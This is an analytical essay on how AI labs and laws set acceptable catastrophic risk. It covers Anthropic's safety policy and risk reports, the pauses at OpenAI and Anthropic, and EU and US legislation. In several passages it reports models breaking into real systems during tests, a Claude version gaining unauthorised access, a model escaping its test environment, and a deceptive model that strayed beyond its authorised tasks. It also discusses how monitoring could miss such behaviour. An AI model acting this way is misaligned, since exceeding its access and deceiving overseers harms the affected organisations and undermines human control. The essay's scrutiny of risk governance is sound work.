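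The argument is most convincing when nobody can undo the existing risk. If a dangerous model's weights are already on thousands of computers, keeping a similar model off the market protects few people. The argument is much weaker when the competitor could still change course. The two companies in the example could both withdraw their models, and a regulator could make them do it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. Competitors' choices change them too, so a company shouldn't treat its competitors' present carelessness as fixed when it calculates its own marginal risk.

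### Karnofsky's case and its critics

According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky defends version 3.0 partly on practical grounds. Anthropic found its existing protections very hard to develop, and Karnofsky thinks no one can currently achieve the highest level of security, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. A promise to pause until that security exists could mean stopping indefinitely. He also thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely, so the company can't count on a government to stop everyone at once.

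Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a bad incentive. If admitting that a model had reached a threshold meant an expensive upgrade or a pause, the company had a reason to decide otherwise. That would leave the public with a false picture of the danger, which may be worse than making no promise at all.

A little evidence supports this. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to a company filing cited in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic might have found the announcement harder to make if it had triggered a pause. But outside reviewers had already found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), so Anthropic may still have had an incentive to delay the announcement.

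Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Keeping it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic, so it would have been a believable signal that the danger was serious and might have moved governments to act. If Anthropic instead reported that the risk was too high and then defended going ahead, the effect would not be the same. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without also adopting the greater openness.

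Williams and Freund were less worried than others when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and the exception for careless competitors meant that it might not have had to. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer a company that is honest about its constraints. They came to view version 3.0 of the policy more favourably mainly because of the risk reports and published safety goals, which they think partly make up for the lost promise. But Anthropic sets those goals, judges its own progress and usually decides what to leave out of the public reports. Some people had understood the promise as binding and now trust the company less, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

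Their best objection is that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, a company that can't make the world safe by itself should push hard for rules that bind every company, and they think Anthropic did less of this than its argument required. They also suggest modest promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. Such promises wouldn't cap the risk, but an outsider could check whether the company had kept them.

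### How the policies score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) compares the policies of 12 companies with practice in other dangerous industries. The researchers drew up 65 criteria covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score only 52%.

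Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The researchers found almost no sign that companies had consulted the public or asked regulators for guidance when deciding how much risk was acceptable, which was one of the scoring criteria. The companies at Seoul had promised to set their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. The Australian survey shows that it is possible to ask the public, though the answers are too rough to set a precise limit.

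These scores measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a company could raise its score by publishing a strict limit even if it then ignored it. The scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which might lose marks for dropping the pause and gain some for its risk reports. The low marks for risk tolerance are harder to dismiss, because readers can easily check whether a policy states a number.

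### Why companies avoid numbers

The companies' main explanation is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough. Meta wrote in 2025 that the science of evaluation was not "sufficiently robust as to provide definitive quantitative metrics" for judging a model. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It learned this partly from its first policy, which required a safety margin, with tests designed to give warning before a sixfold increase in scale could make a model dangerous. It dropped the requirement a year later because its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence.

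OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration. Other industries use these structured arguments to show that a system is safe enough, but OpenAI doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because models become complex in new ways as they grow more capable.

This is a good reason not to let a single estimate decide a release, but a weaker reason to leave the limit unstated, since a company can say how much risk it would accept without knowing how much its model poses. Britain's nuclear regulators kept their limits even though they distrusted low failure estimates for reactor software. Whoever decides that a risk is "sufficiently" small or "justified" also has to form some idea of its size, but nobody else can see that estimate when the policy gives only the vague word. A company that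 thinks its estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten could set a limit of 1 in 1,000 and release a model only if the estimated risk is below 1 in 10,000.

Companies also have a less creditable reason for not stating a number. A company that announced a 0.1% tolerance for human extinction would be publicly accepting 8 million expected deaths, while its competitors could say nothing. Vague wording protects it from that bad publicity, however good its estimates become.

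## What release decisions show about the risk that laboratories accept

Even a laboratory that publishes no risk limit reveals its risk tolerance if its leaders estimate a danger and go ahead anyway. But it is hard to determine which probability applies to their decision.

Suppose the head of a laboratory thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone, and her company releases a new model. Perhaps she thinks the benefits of AI are worth that risk. By the B / (B + L) rule, success would then have to be worth at least a third of what a catastrophe would destroy. If people have 40 years left on average, and only years of life count, AI would have to add at least 13 years to the average life.

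Or perhaps she expects other companies to build the same technology anyway. If she thinks the risk would be 24.9% without her model and 25% with it, the release adds 0.1 percentage points. That shortens each person's life expectancy by about 15 days, so the model needs to add only about 20 days to the average life if all goes well.

The same release is therefore consistent with a tolerance of 25% or one of 0.1%. Seeing what she would do if every competitor stopped would help show which tolerance she holds, but no leading laboratory has been in that position. She would carry on if she thinks the benefits of AI justify a 25% risk. But if she releases because competitors would create the danger anyway, she would have to reconsider, because her company would now be responsible for nearly all of it.

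A developer may also be considering only its own finances. It would then accept more risk than society should, but outsiders could not distinguish its releases from those of a developer that weighs the consequences for everyone.

### What the leaders' estimates refer to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that AI had a 25% chance of going very badly. A year later, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but he judged current models low-risk.

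Both figures cover the whole industry over many years, including models that nobody has built yet, so neither is the risk of one release. Amodei's "very badly" could also include outcomes short of extinction. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over 100 releases by all companies, each would carry about 0.1%. If nearly all of it came from the last ten, those would carry about 1% each and today's models would carry almost none. Hubinger's two judgements are therefore consistent.

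A release can also add to the danger without directly causing harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February acknowledges that the company's models may help others build powerful AI sooner. Competitors can train on the models' outputs or work out how Anthropic made them, and commercial success attracts more investment to the whole field. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether this acceleration raises or lowers the overall risk, since it might also help democracies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. An estimate of the harm one model could do directly would leave out these effects.

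If Hubinger is right, the industry as a whole is acting as if a 10% risk of extinction were acceptable, although no company has chosen that figure and each can say its own share of the risk is small.

### Anthropic's two risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to assessing the risk of its actual conduct than leaders' forecasts do. The February report rated four threats. It rated two risks "very low but not negligible": that a model would sabotage an organisation using it, and that a model would help a small group make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risk from novel weapons, which might do far more damage than COVID-19, "low" but with substantial uncertainty. The ratings cover both the risk that Anthropic's models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

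Anthropic's decisions about novel weapons show the most about its tolerance for risk. It had not extended its filters to every use of its models that might contribute to such weapons, because doing so could hold back useful biology research. It wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would benefit society overall. Anthropic therefore knowingly accepted some risk of a very large catastrophe in exchange for faster research, though it didn't say how much risk.

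Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers the period up to 15 July, sets out its reasoning about misalignment in more detail. Misalignment here means that a model behaves in ways that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical or clearly objectionable. For each kind, the risk is

chance that it exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

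| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist, and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |

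Words like these can describe a wide range of risks. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that a model is misaligned in many situations without anyone knowing. If such a model had a 20% chance of attempting something catastrophic, and safeguards would stop half of the attempts, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.1%, which equals society's break-even probability in the invented release example. If "very unlikely" instead means 0.1%, the risk would be 0.01%.

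The factors also depend on one another. Anthropic's argument relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be able to plan and act without leaving evidence. If that claim is false, both the tests that found little misalignment and the monitoring meant to catch it could fail. A 5% chance that the claim is wrong, with a 2% risk of catastrophe if it is, would add another 0.1 percentage points to the estimated risk.

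For novel biological weapons, Anthropic did give numbers, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It estimates that each well-resourced group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, that an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and that a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade. With about ten such groups, the chance of a catastrophe per decade is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, the same range Mowshowitz reports. He objects that Anthropic itself thinks some groups are probably trying already. If all ten were, the upper figure would rise from 2% to nearly 20%. These numbers seem to describe the threat in general rather than what Claude adds to it, so they don't show how much risk Anthropic accepts either.

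### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it had become less certain. Senior staff had argued on both sides, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

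A similar incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, shows how much the February rating depended on what the company knew at the time. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report, gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, but an error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incident only in August because its first search had missed some of the records, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

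In a larger failure, the biological weapons filters didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Outside firms had hired the contractors, and many of those firms did not screen them well enough to keep out someone who wanted to make a weapon.

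Anthropic later searched the conversations with a model, which marked 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it also concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about had become more likely.

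The eleven months show that a company can expose the public to more risk than it intends. Nobody chose this exposure, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic would have tolerated it. The February report did not cover the contractor platforms, and Anthropic has since corrected its rating of the biological risk at that time from "very low" to "low". An estimate that allows only for known weaknesses will usually be too low, so a company that wants to stay within a limit needs a margin for unknown ones.

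Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low" or "low". The change in rating therefore shows which way its estimate moved, but not how far. The change also had no automatic consequence. Anthropic continued to develop and deploy models, and it hasn't said which rating would make it stop.

### The benefits on the other side of the scale

In section 6.3 of the February report, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Most of the benefits it listed came from having Anthropic in particular among the leading developers. Anthropic can put extra effort into uses such as medicine and education, develop safety methods cheap enough for competitors to copy, and tell governments what advanced models can do. It included the caveat that it might accelerate other developers, an effect it described as hard to analyse.

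It also wrote that it would have to rely more on this part of the argument if the risks rose. By August they had risen, and section 5.3 of the new report listed more achievements. According to Mowshowitz, the list included withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release while selected organisations used it to secure their software, supporting some state safety laws, and publishing information about its own failures. Anthropic again concluded that the benefits justified the risks.

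Some of these benefits are real and would be hard for anyone else to provide. A company without a model as capable as Mythos Preview could not have given defenders early access to one. But Anthropic didn't estimate their total value, so a reader can't tell how much further the risk could rise before it outweighed them. Any company that believes it is more responsible than its competitors could make the same argument. Mowshowitz sees merit in several of Anthropic's claims but notes that the company can't be objective about whether its own existence is good for the world.

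### How much evidence is enough

In the example of the laboratory head, the 25% estimate was given. In practice, someone at the company also has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to call a risk low.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people using the model. METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing unsuitable, and noted that people are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of the work.

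METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research. METR discussed changes with Anthropic and kept its criticism in the updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

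Philosophers call the underlying problem inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

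Suppose an unnecessary pause would cost a developer $1 billion and a disaster would cost it $500 billion. The developer should call a model safe enough to release if the chance of being wrong is below about 0.2%. If the same pause would cost outsiders $2 billion in delayed benefits and the disaster would cost them $99.5 trillion, they should agree only if that chance is below about 0.002%. A 0.1% chance of being wrong is within the developer's limit but 50 times the outsiders' limit. Which models get released can therefore depend on who judges the evidence, even if the written threshold stays the same.

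The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. On this view, Anthropic could publish its best estimate of the risk and let a regulator decide whether it was low enough. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on a probability means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough.

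In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument by showing that scientists face the same problem long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method or decide how to record an ambiguous observation. In one of her examples, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours, and so about how dangerous the chemical dioxin was. Anthropic made a choice of this kind in how it handled the missing survey answer, even if it was only a slip. Someone more worried about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm might have counted the answer as unknown or asked the person again.

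The later disagreement between Anthropic and METR over the threshold for automated research was similar. In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold. Both organisations used the same threshold but disagreed about what the evidence showed. A false alarm would have meant extra work and publicity for Anthropic, while most of the harm from a missed warning would fall on other people.

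This doesn't prove that Anthropic's interests affected its judgement. METR has different incentives and agreed with the low ratings for automated research in both reports, which is a good reason to take those ratings seriously. But readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) separately reviewed the misalignment section, working only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it removed nothing.

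### Models held back and training delayed

Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of its risk tolerance than ratings are. Delaying a release makes sense if the reduction in the probability of a loss the company wants to avoid, multiplied by the size of that loss, is greater than what the company gives up by waiting.

Anthropic's decision not to release an internal model, which it calls Model 2, is weak evidence of caution. The model is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which was among Anthropic's strongest at the time. But the company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains with no plan to release. Anthropic may therefore have given up little revenue by withholding it. Staff also use Model 2 heavily for coding and other internal work. Keeping it internal protects the public from criminals who might misuse it,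 but does much less to prevent sabotage or runaway automated research, which could begin inside the company.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 more clearly delayed its own work. In July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says early evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run remained on hold after that, though smaller ones continued.

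The pause came when investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth, Liu (2026) reports in *Slamming on the Brakes* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Suppose the pause cost OpenAI $1 billion, about two weeks of revenue at the rate Liu reports. That figure is probably too high, because the company kept selling its existing models. If OpenAI counted only a possible loss of $500 billion to itself, the pause was worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points. If it counted a loss of $100 trillion to society, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points would have been enough. The pause is therefore consistent with OpenAI seeing either a fairly large risk to itself or a tiny risk to everybody.

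The timing suggests that the company's own interests mattered, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits or new regulation. Liu also reports that commentators suspect laboratories could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell such an excuse from a real safety concern. OpenAI again stopped work on its most capable models from 20 September, after one had escaped its test environment, according to an AI-written news summary in SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026).

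That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is good evidence that OpenAI has a standard that a nearly finished product can fail. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI weighs harm to third parties, because paying customers don't want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions either. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision probably caused a delay of several weeks.

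Amodei's announcement of 30 November is harder to explain by self-interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. These decisions may give Anthropic a reputation for caution, but they also give competitors time to catch up.

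The training delay may still have little effect on the world's risk. In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and other companies haven't stopped.

A delay that short could still be worthwhile. Even on Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once, waiting two or three days would lose about as many lives, in expectation, as a 0.005% chance of killing everyone. The delay would save lives on balance if better security and alignment lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.005 percentage points.

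The delay shows that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety while competitors continue. It doesn't show how much risk Anthropic would accept in January if the work on security and alignment took longer than six weeks, because Amodei announced a minimum delay rather than a level of risk the next model must meet.

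## What AI laws require and who they let choose the number

Neither European nor American law sets an acceptable level of risk for Anthropic. Laws on frontier models mostly require a developer to write down its own limits, follow them and show officials that it has. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills with rules abroad by the think tank CSIS, finds four recurring requirements: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to prevent catastrophes. A law can contain all four without limiting the risk that remains. Someone still has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable, and the people exposed to it seldom take part.

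### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and face matching by the police. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to manage its risks for as long as people use it. The provider must identify foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and reduce them by changing the design, adding controls, and informing and training buyers. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

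The Act doesn't specify who decides how much risk is acceptable. Because the duty to manage risk falls on the provider, the provider decides, much as a medical device company writes its own risk criteria. The provider must also test the system against error limits set in advance, but the Act requires only that these limits suit the system's purpose.

Suppose a vendor's software screens 1,000 job applications, 200 of them from people who could do the job. The vendor might allow the software to wrongly reject 10% of the qualified people, or 20 applicants, while a rival allows 3%, or six. Both could comply if they gave good reasons and stated the software's accuracy in the instructions. An employer with one vacancy would hardly notice the difference, since at least 180 good candidates remain, but each person wrongly rejected loses a chance at the job.

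For most uses on the list, the provider also certifies its own compliance. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. National authorities can order changes even to a compliant system if they find that it endangers people.

The Act's preamble encourages providers to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", but this isn't binding. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies must assess how it could affect people's rights and name the groups at risk, but they don't have to consult those groups. Anyone can complain to an authority afterwards, and people can demand an explanation of some decisions about them. An applicant could therefore challenge the vendor's error rate only after the software was in use.

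She will have to wait for those protections. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Different duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies that provide the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms that could spread widely through society. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must meet the same legal duties another way.

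A signatory has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then explains and justifies how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the total risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for flaws in its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this structure, with a section on the "systemic risk acceptance determination" and tiers for the same four risks.

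The company may go ahead if it decides the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then reassess the risk. Anthropic signed the Code, so in Europe it is still committed to proceeding only when it judges the risks acceptable, although it dropped a similar promise from its own policy in February 2026.

The Code leaves a lot of room for disagreement over what is acceptable. Suppose two companies each expect 1,000 dangerous requests a year. One requires its filter to stop 99% of them and the other requires 90%, so ten get through at the first and 100 at the second. Each company could write a plausible justification for its choice.

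The European Commission's AI Office can reject a poor justification. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the Code much stronger than a purely voluntary policy. If the office repeatedly rejects filters that stop only 90% of dangerous requests, it will in effect set a minimum without a public decision on what that minimum should be.

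About 1,000 participants, including civil society groups, helped draft the Code, but the procedure they worked on lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. A signatory must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead, and it could comply by answering that they do not.

A company can also have most of the required documents and still be unsafe. In November 2025, METR (2025) published a sample framework for developers to adapt, based mainly on the Code and partly on Californian law. METR warned that the sample might not fully comply with either, and said it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

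### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the results affect its decision to release the model. The company must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

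Under the law, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, because they have most of the expertise. Officials check the companies' claims. The aim is to learn enough about the risks to write better rules later. Until then, a developer breaks the law if it ignores its own threshold but not if it sets one that is too loose, and a vague threshold is the easiest to obey.

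New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature originally passed would have forbidden releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, so a court might have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a similar bill.

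Both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These figures set a minimum severity without limiting how likely the incident may be. The table applies them to four invented models, assuming that each could cause the kind of incident the laws cover, such as a cyberattack.

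| Model | Yearly chance of harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Does the event count as a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 60 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 0.006 | Yes |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 | Yes |
| D | Near certain | 40 in each of ten incidents | 400 | No |

Model A is 1,000 times as likely as B to cause the same event, and neither law specifies what probability is too high. The definition requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which might exclude B, but gives no number for "material". Model D would kill 400 people a year but falls outside the definition because no single incident is large enough. Britain's rule for industrial sites also refers to 50 deaths but adds a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, which makes it a risk threshold.

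Members of the public can report incidents to the California authorities, and the law protects certain employees who warn of danger, but neither group has any say in setting the thresholds.

### A federal definition of acceptable

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further by defining what is acceptable. Developers would have to reduce a model's risks until its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is close to the B / (B + L) rule, which gave society a limit of about 0.1% in the invented release example.

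The same rule permits almost any level of risk when the catastrophe is small. At $10 million per death, an accident that kills 51 people is a loss of about $0.5 billion, so a model worth $100 billion would pass the test even if it were certain to cause that accident. The bill doesn't require the benefits to reach the people who bear the risk.

The July bill also wouldn't give one person the job of estimating the benefits and risks. Each large developer would describe its own risk thresholds. The largest would hire a private verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. Each verifier would propose its own methods, and an official would approve them. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

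Developers would also have to report incidents that hurt nobody, such as losing control of a model. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* supports this requirement but objects that officials would see a lot yet could act only on large events.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The same complaint applies to a bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to members of Congress. Politico obtained a copy in October 2026, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the bill. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as this didn't affect the evaluator's independence. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which would then ask a federal judge in Washington to block the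 model. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

The bill uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Officials would also have to show that the danger was "imminent" and that nothing else could prevent it, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar" and argued that the bill would leave people less safe than doing nothing, partly because it would stop states from enforcing tougher laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the figures came directly from California law and that the government could still use its other powers. He accepted that it might be time to reconsider the figures.

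Cimino is right about the origin of the figures, but each law uses them differently. In California they determine which dangers a company must assess and write about, so they apply before anyone knows how likely a danger is. In Anthropic's bill they help determine when the government may intervene. The bill's requirement that the danger be imminent probably matters more than the figure of 50 deaths. For example, Model C in the table might help a terrorist who needs two years to prepare an attack. A judge could find the danger enormous but not imminent, and blocking the model once the danger became imminent would be too late if the terrorist already had the instructions.

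Anthropic has reasons for wanting a high bar for blocking models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports a power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but also calls for safeguards against misuse of that power. A government could use a loosely worded power to punish a company it disliked. A judge protects against that, and could do so even under a lower standard, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework recommends that Congress override state laws only if it passes a federal system at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures.

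### Proposals for government standards

Other proposals would have officials set the standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, would give the national standards agency, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would require certain safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, to check the safeguards as the companies build them.

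The proposal is modeled on biosafety levels, which require much stronger containment for a laboratory that studies Ebola than for one that studies harmless bacteria. Like capability thresholds, those levels link a hazard to a set of precautions without specifying an acceptable probability of escape. The agencies could therefore take the choice away from companies without ever publishing such a probability.

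*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that Congress had by early December. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would set the standard | Who would test models | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, by defining the danger that allows a block | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge |
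| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Mostly developers, as it has no binding federal standards | Independent verifiers | The government |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, through its approval decisions | Independent verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |

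Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would allow the government's AI testing centre to limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. This could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit could work even if nobody could estimate a particular model's risk, because it gives people more time to find problems.

A Senate draft reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also impose a duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If courts enforced that duty, judges or juries would decide what risk had been reasonable, probably after an accident. A jury would give ordinary people a say in that decision, but too late to prevent a catastrophe.

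Governments have made less progress together. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The declaration sets no common risk limits or deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

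### The case for letting governments choose

The main argument for public limits is legitimacy, since voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk but not the head of an AI company. Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues for public limits on grounds of legitimacy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report concludes that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept. It lists the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's protection.

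Independence is a separate advantage. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that food and drug companies don't have the final say on whether their products are safe. When Google reported that a model might soon reach one of its critical levels, Google had defined that level itself and would also decide whether the model had reached it. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society groups to help choose the thresholds as well as check them, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

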